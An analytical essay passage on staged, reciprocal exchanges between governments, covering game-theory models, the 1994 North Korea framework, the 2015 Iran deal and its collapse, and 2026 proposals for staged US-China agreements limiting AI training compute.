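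Some exchanges become easier to complete near the end. In 1991 Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied partners who contribute in turn to a joint project. In the version that Martin and Schlag describe, the partners pay only if their contributions reach the total needed. The last contributor has a strong reason to finish, because a small payment completes the whole project. Negotiators could apply this idea by making the early steps worth little to either side until both have taken the last one.

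### Reassurance and harder bargaining

A government that doubts the other side's intentions can also look for a risky concession. In political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, a concession builds trust if a trustworthy government would risk making it but an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

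Suppose an honest government expects to gain 11 from the ten-step exchange, including 5 from later agreements that it leads to. A cheat that does not value later agreements can gain 7. A unilateral concession that sets a government back by 8 would leave the honest one 3 ahead and the cheat 1 behind, so a cheat would not make it. If the two sides exchanged everything at once, the cheat would gain 16. With any concession large enough to deter the cheat, the honest government would then lose more than the 11 it expects to gain. Staging can therefore make a concession evidence of honesty by reducing what a cheat can gain.

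*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. But laboratory players risk far less than governments do, and the experiments cannot show how large a concession a real government would need to make.

A valuable relationship can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon points out that governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that a long future gives them more reason to hold out for better ones. If an agreement will last for decades, a slightly better share is worth years of delay. But a long future does not always produce a deadlock. In one of his examples, the better of two possible deals is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and both governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even if they bargain as wastefully as the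 model allows, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

In a staged exchange, the governments could argue over who goes first, how large the early steps are and who holds the security. The more they value their continuing relationship, the safer the last step is, but the more reason both have to hold out over these terms. Fearon also warns that governments seldom bargain seriously unless they already think they can enforce the result. Anyone who studies only the agreements that governments reached or seriously negotiated may therefore underestimate the problem of cheating.

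### Lumps and shifts in power

Some promises do not divide into small parts. Suppose each side owes one large item that costs 4 to provide and six smaller ones that cost 1 each, all worth 1.6 times their cost to the receiver. If they exchange the large items last, the relationship must be worth 4 to deter cheating at that step. If they exchange them first, a side that cheats on the large item saves 4 but loses the relationship and the net gain of 3.6 from the six later steps. A relationship worth 1 is then enough for every step, including the last, where cheating saves only 1. So if the governments are confident of each other's intentions, they should begin with whatever they cannot divide.

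Splitting an exchange into stages does not help if one side has a single item and the other has a hundred instalments. Either the first side gives up the item before receiving every instalment, or the second delivers every instalment before receiving the item. Schelling suggests dropping the parts that cannot be divided, or tying the agreement to preparatory acts that can. To stop a man from kicking a dog, for example, one could threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Two governments could exchange the preparations for a handover one at a time, although the handover itself would still be a single step.

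Staging is less likely to work when a step reduces how much one side needs the other. Suppose the relationship is worth 3 to one government at the start, but what it receives makes it more self-sufficient, so that by the tenth and last step the relationship is worth only 0.5. It will then cheat at that step, because cheating saves it 1. If the other government foresees this, it has less reason to perform at the ninth step, and the exchange may unravel. Staging therefore depends on how much the relationship is worth at the end, after both sides have received almost everything they wanted.

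The danger is greater if a government can use its new strength against its partner. Fearon describes states that refuse a profitable agreement because they fear their partner will grow stronger and later threaten them or extract concessions. He treats this as a commitment problem, since the stronger state cannot credibly promise to hold back. Smaller steps would delay the shift in power, but the weaker state would have to stop the exchange before it became too weak to resist.

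### False alarms and small shortfalls

Smaller steps mean more checks, and every check can go wrong. Suppose each one has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a breach that never happened, and both governments have agreed to stop at the first report. If both comply, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent over ten steps and about 64 per cent over twenty. Past some point, the added risk of a mistaken breakdown outweighs the reduced temptation to cheat.

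Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, proves a more drastic result for games like that of Lockwood and Thomas. If each player sees the other's contribution with even a tiny, smoothly varying error, neither ever contributes anything. The result applies when players can contribute any amount, including slightly less than they promised. Some staged agreements may still hold under imperfect monitoring, since inspectors can often tell with near certainty whether a garrison has left. But the result is a good reason to choose steps whose completion is hard to dispute.

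The two governments could also respond to an alarm by investigating. If they continue the exchange during a one-step investigation, the detection lag is one step and the relationship must be worth 2 instead of 1. If they pause the exchange, the relationship need only be worth 1, but either side can then cause a delay by raising a doubtful complaint.

Small deliberate shortfalls cause a different problem. Suppose one government delivers 10 per cent less than it promised at each of the ten steps. The other still gains 4.4 instead of 6, so it will hesitate to end the exchange over such a small breach. Schelling noticed that someone can evade a threat this way when the act is divisible but the retaliation comes only "in the large economy size". He recommends dividing the response too. A foreign aid donor, for instance, could answer each small misuse of funds with a small cut. A government could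 likewise threaten to withhold 10 per cent of its own next step, which is much more credible than threatening to end the exchange.

Sometimes neither side can observe what it wants from the other. An employer cannot measure a salesman's effort, so it pays commission on sales. Schelling gives several such examples and concludes that the parties may have to set an arbitrary but visible standard. Such a standard can give the wrong result, since a salesman may work hard and sell nothing, or do nothing and have a lucky month.

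### When someone else has to perform

Schelling's examples of promises that nobody can reliably check include a government's agreement to recommend an act to its parliament. If parliament rejects the act, the other side cannot tell whether the government really tried. In 1783, Congress made this kind of promise about confiscated estates.

In the ten-step exchange, whoever decides whether to perform is assumed to lose the relationship by refusing. This is often not true of governments. A national government might value a trading relationship at 10, but if a legislator who values it at almost nothing can block the next step, even ten small steps may fail. A security doesn't help either if, like the forts, it puts no pressure on the people who can block performance.

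More steps can also make this worse. If each of ten steps needs a new vote with a 95 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one vote will fail, even if the government is sincere. The other side would see a missed step and might stop. It is safer for a legislature to approve all the steps together and leave officials to carry them out, as Congress did with the three instalments in 1802.

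## Two later staged bargains: North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

The United States has twice tried to settle a nuclear dispute through a staged exchange. In 1994 it promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if North Korea stopped work that could produce plutonium for bombs. In 2015 it and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Inspectors could check the main steps of both bargains, and for several years they confirmed that both countries were taking them. Both bargains still collapsed, the first after American officials concluded that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium at places the inspectors did not visit, and the second after a new American president withdrew while Iran was complying.

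### Oil and reactors in return for a freeze

In 1994 North Korea had one small working reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones. All three used graphite, a design well suited to making plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, circulated the text of the bargain as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). These were its main steps, some of which later arrangements spelled out:

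| Step | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and lets the IAEA watch them | 21 November 1994 | North Korea did so on time |
| The United States begins oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year | 21 January 1995 | They began on time, but later shipments often came late |
| The two sides sign a contract for two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bombs | Target of 21 April 1995 | They signed on 15 December 1995 |
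| North Korea accounts to the IAEA for all its nuclear material | After "a significant portion" of the reactor project, but before key nuclear parts arrive | Never |
| North Korea sends its spent fuel abroad | As those parts begin to arrive | Never |
| The new reactors are ready and the old ones are gone | Target of 2003 for the new reactors | Never |

North Korea moved first, as Britain did in 1796, but it gave up less because it could restart its small reactor within months. It lost more from the freeze on its two larger reactors, which never ran.

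Each side also kept a security until late in the exchange. KEDO, the consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to build the reactors, would hold back the key nuclear parts needed to run them. North Korea would keep about 8,000 spent fuel rods, sealed and under inspection. The parts were the better security because KEDO had little other use for them. The rods had the same fault as the forts, since North Korea could gain by keeping them and extracting the plutonium.

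### Who could delay the American half

The American promises depended heavily on Congress. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) pledged "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but a president cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by government auditors at the GAO, described the framework as a non-binding political agreement and explained that it would not have been in the United States' interest to be legally obliged to supply reactors and oil.

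Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won both houses of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that Congress was critical to whether the administration could carry out the deal. The House had to vote only once, in 1796, on the money for the Jay Treaty, but the oil needed new money every year, so Congress could hold up deliveries without ever voting to end the agreement. North Korea's government did not have this problem because nobody at home could overrule its leader.

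The reactors fell much further behind than the oil deliveries. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Major Breakthrough in Implementing US-North Korea Framework Agreement* (1999), KEDO signed the main construction contract on 15 December 1999, four years to the day after the supply agreement. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete for them until August 2002. The United States did not cause all of the delay. A North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in 1996, and North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. South Korea and Japan were paying for most of the reactors, and each incident made them reluctant to continue.

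The delay also led to a dispute about the inspections. According to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, the United States pressed North Korea to start cooperating on the full accounting before the reactor project reached the agreed point. The IAEA expected the work to take three or four years, so starting late would have delayed the reactors again. North Korea could reply that the text did not yet require its cooperation. Both positions were reasonable because the text defined the agreed point only as completion of "a significant portion" of the project, which is hardly more precise than Carmarthen's "a real Determination".

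### The collapse of 2002

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment is another route to a bomb and does not need a reactor. The Americans reported that the officials had admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied having done so. KEDO stopped supplying oil from December. Within weeks North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons. It extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. By then KEDO had withdrawn its last workers from the site and cancelled the reactors.

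The freeze covered "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities", and the framework did not mention enrichment by name. It committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants, though the IAEA was not looking for hidden plants. The detection lag was close to zero at Yongbyon but probably several years elsewhere, and North Korea could expect up to another 500,000 tons of oil in each of those years.

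Critics of the framework think North Korea never meant to give up the bomb and accepted the deal's benefits while it switched to another route to the bomb. When KEDO cancelled the reactors, it also blamed North Korea, citing the country's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that the supply agreement required. But KEDO belonged to the other side of the bargain, and it made this statement more than three years after the freeze ended.

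Defenders answer that the United States was late with nearly everything it had promised, including closer relations and a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. An American review of nuclear policy, leaked to the press in early 2002, listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. On this view, North Korea turned to uranium enrichment as a safeguard because the United States was not keeping its promises.

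North Korea seems to have begun acquiring enrichment equipment from Pakistan in the late 1990s, when the reactors were already late but before the review. That timing is consistent with a government that had always planned to cheat or with one that was losing faith in the deal. The suspicion had some basis, since North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant in 2010, but it is much less clear how far the work had got by 2002.

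Even if North Korea cheated from the start, stopping the oil may have been a mistake. Oil was the main benefit it was receiving, so without it North Korea had little reason to continue a freeze that was working. A smaller cut might have kept the rods under seal while the two sides argued about enrichment. But continuing full deliveries would have taught North Korea that it could break its promises anywhere outside Yongbyon without consequences.

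The breach took place outside the agreed steps, but the order of those steps made it harder to discover. The full accounting, which was the step most likely to expose hidden work, was tied to progress on the reactors, so every delay in building them also delayed the inspections.

### How the Iran deal ordered its steps

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, avoided several of these problems. They set out the order of the steps in a separate schedule, which the European Union's diplomatic service publishes as *Annex V*.

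| Stage | Date | Iran's part | The other side's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Prepares to carry out its nuclear commitments | Prepares the legal acts that will lift sanctions |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms that Iran has taken the agreed steps | Sanctions relief takes effect at the same time |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 at the latest | Seeks its parliament's approval for wider inspections | The EU ends more sanctions, and the American president asks Congress to end others |
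| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Some limits continue | The UN closes the case, unless its sanctions have returned |

Iran did the physical work first. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. The EU had already adopted the regulation ending its sanctions, and the United States had already issued waivers, both to take effect on Implementation Day. Iran therefore did not have to wait for a debate in Washington or Brussels after finishing its work. This was about as close to a simultaneous exchange as the two sides could get when one was removing machinery and the other was changing laws.

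Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA ask to visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. The North Korean framework had nothing like this until its late accounting stage. The protocol made it likely that inspectors would detect secret work sooner, though they still needed some reason to ask about a particular place.

Some steps were easier to reverse than others. Iran could reinstall centrifuges from storage and enrich more uranium, but it could not reuse the Arak core. The American president could restore sanctions by declining to renew a waiver, because the laws behind them remained in force. According to a note in the annex, the United States was lifting only sanctions aimed at non-Americans. Most trade between the two countries therefore stayed illegal, and the deal gave few American companies a reason to defend it.

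The United States would not give more lasting relief until Transition Day, and even then the president promised only to "seek" suitable legislation. Iran's government likewise promised to "seek" its parliament's ratification of the Additional Protocol. Both promises resembled the one Congress made in 1783 about Loyalist estates.

### The clause restoring sanctions

The UN sanctions ended on Implementation Day, but the annex left them "subject to re-imposition" if there was "significant non-performance" by Iran. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set out the procedure, often called snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off.

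Ordinarily Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the clause, keeping the sanctions relief required a resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The three therefore held collateral that no other Council member could take away. Unlike the forts, it brought its holders little direct benefit, since their own companies lost business when sanctions returned.

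But like Jefferson's rule, the clause let the accuser judge whether there had been a serious breach. It also restored all the old UN measures at once, so it was poorly suited to small violations. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments in whole or in part, so any party that used the clause could expect to lose what remained of the deal.

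It worked in only one direction. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to a joint commission and then stop meeting its own commitments, but it could not make anyone restore sanctions relief. Iran's only real security was its ability to resume nuclear work.

### Withdrawal and Iran's reply

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and ordered American sanctions restored, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Britain, France and Germany wanted to continue, but like Congress in the 1780s, they had made a promise that others had to carry out. They could not order private companies to trade with Iran, and most large companies cared more about access to the American market.

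Iran waited a year, then in May 2019 began reducing its compliance in steps, which it announced roughly 60 days apart. In July it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the level of enrichment. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow site. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges. Inspectors could still check each change, and Iran offered to reverse them all if its sanctions relief was restored.

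Schelling had recommended dividing a response into steps like this, but here it failed. The pressure fell mainly on the Europeans, who could not lift American sanctions. The steps were also less reversible than Iran claimed, because its engineers would remember what they had learned from better centrifuges. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring larger steps. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

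The Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. The two sides argued about who should return to compliance first. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, and Biden had no power to give one.

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such agreements, blames the American withdrawal. Its *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the deal effective and verifiable and says Trump left it "despite Iran's compliance". Critics blame the deal's design. Its main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, it ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups Iran supported, and Iran had not been honest about its past work on weapons. In their view, Iran only had to wait for the limits to lapse to have both sanctions relief and a large enrichment industry.

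The critics were right that the end of the schedule was weak, but that weakness cannot explain why the deal collapsed in 2018, when the main limits on enrichment had years to run. The American withdrawal also brought forward the enrichment they feared. The immediate cause of the collapse was an election, which no order of steps could have prevented. But the design did make it easy for the United States to leave, since American sanctions relief depended on waivers and the country had almost no trade with Iran to lose.

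### Restored sanctions and the position in 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting them. Britain, France and Germany had been threatening for months to use the clause, and on 28 August they started its 30-day clock. The UN sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before the clause would have expired. The expiry date gave the three countries a reason to act then, even if they would have preferred to keep the threat in reserve.

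The clause prevented Russia or China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it did not prevent them from vetoing the monitoring of those sanctions. Both countries deny that the sanctions are in force. The Security Council could not agree on whom to appoint to the expert panel that was supposed to report violations, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China used a veto to end the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

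By then the United States and Iran had fought a war. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The memorandum reopened the strait and gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end its sanctions. American officials who read out a draft described the early sanctions relief as waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Iran sign agreement that U.S. claims will dilute Tehran's uranium* (2026). Iran had seen in 2018 how quickly a president could end such waivers.

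Fighting resumed within two weeks, and the two governments again disagreed about the order of events. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV said in *Iran says talks with US contingent on implementation of key MoU provisions* (2026) that indirect talks would begin only once the memorandum's terms were in effect. The 60 days ended in August without a deal.

Inspections are now stuck much as the forts and debts were in 1786. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Pezeshkian replied that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening to attack. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back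 (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). A week later the United States and the three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) quotes the remark and adds that the IAEA has seen regular traffic near the tunnels where Iran is believed to store its enriched uranium. Each government therefore holds something it values for its own sake, as Britain did at Detroit, and neither is in a hurry to exchange it.

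### What two failures can prove

Britain and the United States repaired the Jay Treaty within three years of the American walkout in 1799, while their trade was growing and merchants on both sides were waiting to be paid. The United States had hardly any trade with North Korea or Iran, and attempts to repair those bargains failed. In 2005 North Korea signed a statement with the United States and four other countries promising "commitment for commitment, action for action", but it tested its first nuclear bomb the next year.

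Staged bargains can hold without much trade between the parties. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded little with each other, destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years while inspectors from each side watched. They had other reasons to keep the bargain, including further arms agreements that both wanted.

North Korea and Iran are also well-known cases largely because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often staged bargains fail. Both involved nuclear weapons and a much stronger partner, the United States, where a new president can reverse the last one's policy. American politics may therefore explain as much of the failures as the staging does. No one can know whether North Korea would have stayed away from enrichment if the reactors had arrived on time.

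Two cases are still enough to show that good inspections do not guarantee that an agreement will last. In 2018, the United States left the Iran agreement even though inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

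## Proposals for staged AI agreements between states

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had promised to do anything in return for a step by the other. The most detailed plan for moving from such talks to binding limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone unless developers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of fifteen articles, which MIRI published in November 2025 and has since revised. An appendix describes six stages, from a joint declaration to the safe development of superintelligence, but gives no dates for them and does not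 make either country's next step depend on the other's last one.

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they instead limit training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

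The draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Developers would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft bans training above 10²⁴, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already over that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running these models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP in any further round of training.

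The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computation.

Another appendix proposes that governments register their largest groups of chips first. Its table lists the deadlines next to the time each group would need to reach the prohibited level, and gives group sizes in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

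| Size of cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster would need to reach the limit, except for the largest clusters. Article V itself is stricter and gives each country 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities.

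Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are the hardest to hide and hold most of the world's AI chips. The last steps would then be the smallest, as in the "reverse gradualism" that Martin and Schlag recommend. Both countries would register their chips by the same dates, much as Britain and the United States paid their instalments under the 1802 convention. But Scher and colleagues warn that a phased schedule might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

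The low limit gives the other side time to react. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would pass it in 28 hours, less than the 36 hours the draft gives an accused government just to acknowledge a complaint. But the model at that point would be no larger than dozens that already exist, and a training run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster almost four months. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish that larger run in twelve days, though a site that size would be very hard to hide.

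### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. That body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

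Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, would also require consensus. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, but China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The Iran deal's clause on UN sanctions also kept a veto from protecting the accused country, and an AI agreement could easily copy either rule.

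The two governments would have more power over each other's training. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and the draft does not list grounds for refusal. If China obstructed inspections, American inspectors could stop approving Chinese runs, and Chinese inspectors could do the same if the United States obstructed inspections. Scher and colleagues intend this rule as a safety check, but it would also give each country something to withhold for as long as the agreement lasted, so there would be no last run after which cheating became safe. But the rule could also cause a deadlock like the one on the debt commission in Philadelphia.

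### The six stages

The stages of the appendix are as follows.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| One | Declare jointly that they will not use AI for certain purposes or be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; start tracking chips and research; share limited information |
| Two | Open secure channels between senior officials; confidentially disclose their most important AI systems and data centres each year; give notice of large training runs |
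| Three | Negotiate the limits on training, chips and research; test ways of checking how chips are used |
| Four | Carry out the full agreement, with other countries |
| Five | Use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power |
| Six | Develop superintelligence safely |

Scher and colleagues do not specify what one country must do before the other moves to the next stage. They expect governments to take larger steps as political will grows, and each stage to reinforce the next. They come closest to setting a condition at the end, when the restrictions might lift once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI. That condition depends on scientific progress and would apply to everyone.

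Neither country moves first, because they take almost every early step together. The appendix does not specify what would happen if one of them broke a promise in the first three stages. If China left a large data centre out of its yearly disclosure, the United States could leave one out of its own or refuse to go on to Stage Four, but it could have done either even if China had complied.

The appendix calls its stages a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", although the main text says that the agreement can be staged "as we propose". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents a similar sequence as one way countries might reach a deal. This outline should not be judged as a finished timetable, but anyone who wants to use it to enforce promises would have to add the conditions.

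Stage Four is a far larger step than those before it. A country could sign the declaration, open the channel and disclose most of its data centres with little sacrifice, and still refuse to stop training. The early stages would therefore be useful mainly for giving both countries time to learn how to check each other before either gave up anything important.

Stage Four would also need legislatures to act. An American president can sign a declaration alone, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the government might have to take over privately owned chips and compensate the owners, and Congress would have to provide the money. They point out that Congress passed laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it can also threaten to refuse, as the House did over the Jay Treaty in 1796.

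### Breach and withdrawal

Once the full agreement was in force, a government could complain about a breach and expect an explanation within five days. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the council would presumably have to agree that there had been a breach, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

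A country with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence could act without waiting for the council. It could restrict trade, freeze assets or ban visas, and as a last resort sabotage or bomb the chips. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. As under Jefferson's rule, the accuser would judge the breach for itself. But the draft requires more of the accuser than Jefferson's rule did. It must explain its action publicly, name the conditions for stopping and stop once they are met.

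Between two nuclear powers, bombing would be a dangerous response to a small breach, and each would doubt the other's threat to do it. The threat of sanctions is more believable because a government can impose them gradually and without the council's agreement. Sanctions also depend on trade, and the United States trades heavily with China, though not with Iran.

The draft's listed responses to a breach do not include suspending one's own limits. Doing so would mean resuming the training that the draft's supporters think could kill everyone. If both governments shared that fear, neither would be much tempted to cheat. The problem is harder if one government thinks the danger is real but small and the advantage of being ahead is large. That government would gain by cheating, and its rival would have to either punish it by other means or join the race.

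A country could leave the agreement on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. The draft therefore requires the most expensive step from a country that has already decided the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Scher and colleagues admit this is "challenging" and cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

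### Dialogue without negotiation

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that technical experts from the two countries should meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and that the two governments should not bargain over AI safety at all. The first topics would be cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

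They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure wise, not just because the other had agreed to do the same. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither leader's policy depended on the other's.

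Parallel action needs no enforcement, since each country does what it would have done alone. It suits sharing a test for dangerous abilities, which requires little sacrifice and helps both countries. But it cannot produce a limit on training that each would accept only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the talks have restored some trust. Each country could learn from the talks that the other is competent and willing to share, but not whether it would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice.

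There is still a good argument for starting this modestly. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep American controls on chip exports out of the new talks to avoid a similar problem. Linking the subjects would give each government more to withhold, but a quarrel over chips could then stop experts from discussing bioweapons, much as the quarrel over debts stopped compensation for American shipowners in 1799.

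Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This is the closest of the 2026 proposals to a reciprocal bargain, but the aims that MacCarthy and Schonander quote do not make one country's constraint depend on the other's or specify whose would come first. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments define red lines for matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. Each would then know what the other considered intolerable, but this proposal does not include an exchange of steps either.

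MacCarthy and Schonander describe the clearest conditional trade in this debate, but they reject it. The United States would let China buy more powerful chips if China restricted its open models, whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. The United States could stop shipments if China broke its word, but China could not recall a model once it was public, so the United States would have to limit how much it shipped between releases. They object that China would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they note that the United States encourages open models at home.

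### What the governments have agreed

Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry later confirmed that they had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

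They went further during Xi's state visit to the United States in September. The White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), prints the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had said both sides agreed to the new name. Berkowitz also noted a more serious gap, since it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would have to tell the other.

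The channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese network by accident, a prompt explanation might keep China from treating the damage as an attack. Under a later agreement, the same channel could help sort false alarms from real breaches. But a country that stayed silent after an incident would lose nothing that the September announcements had promised it.

In November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders were gathering. There Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*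 (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). The agreement covers much more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Each country could keep this promise on its own, but the other would struggle to tell whether it had.

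On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could make later promises easier to enforce, but Britain still has to persuade other countries to accept them, including the United States, whose president had opposed global rules eleven days before the announcement.

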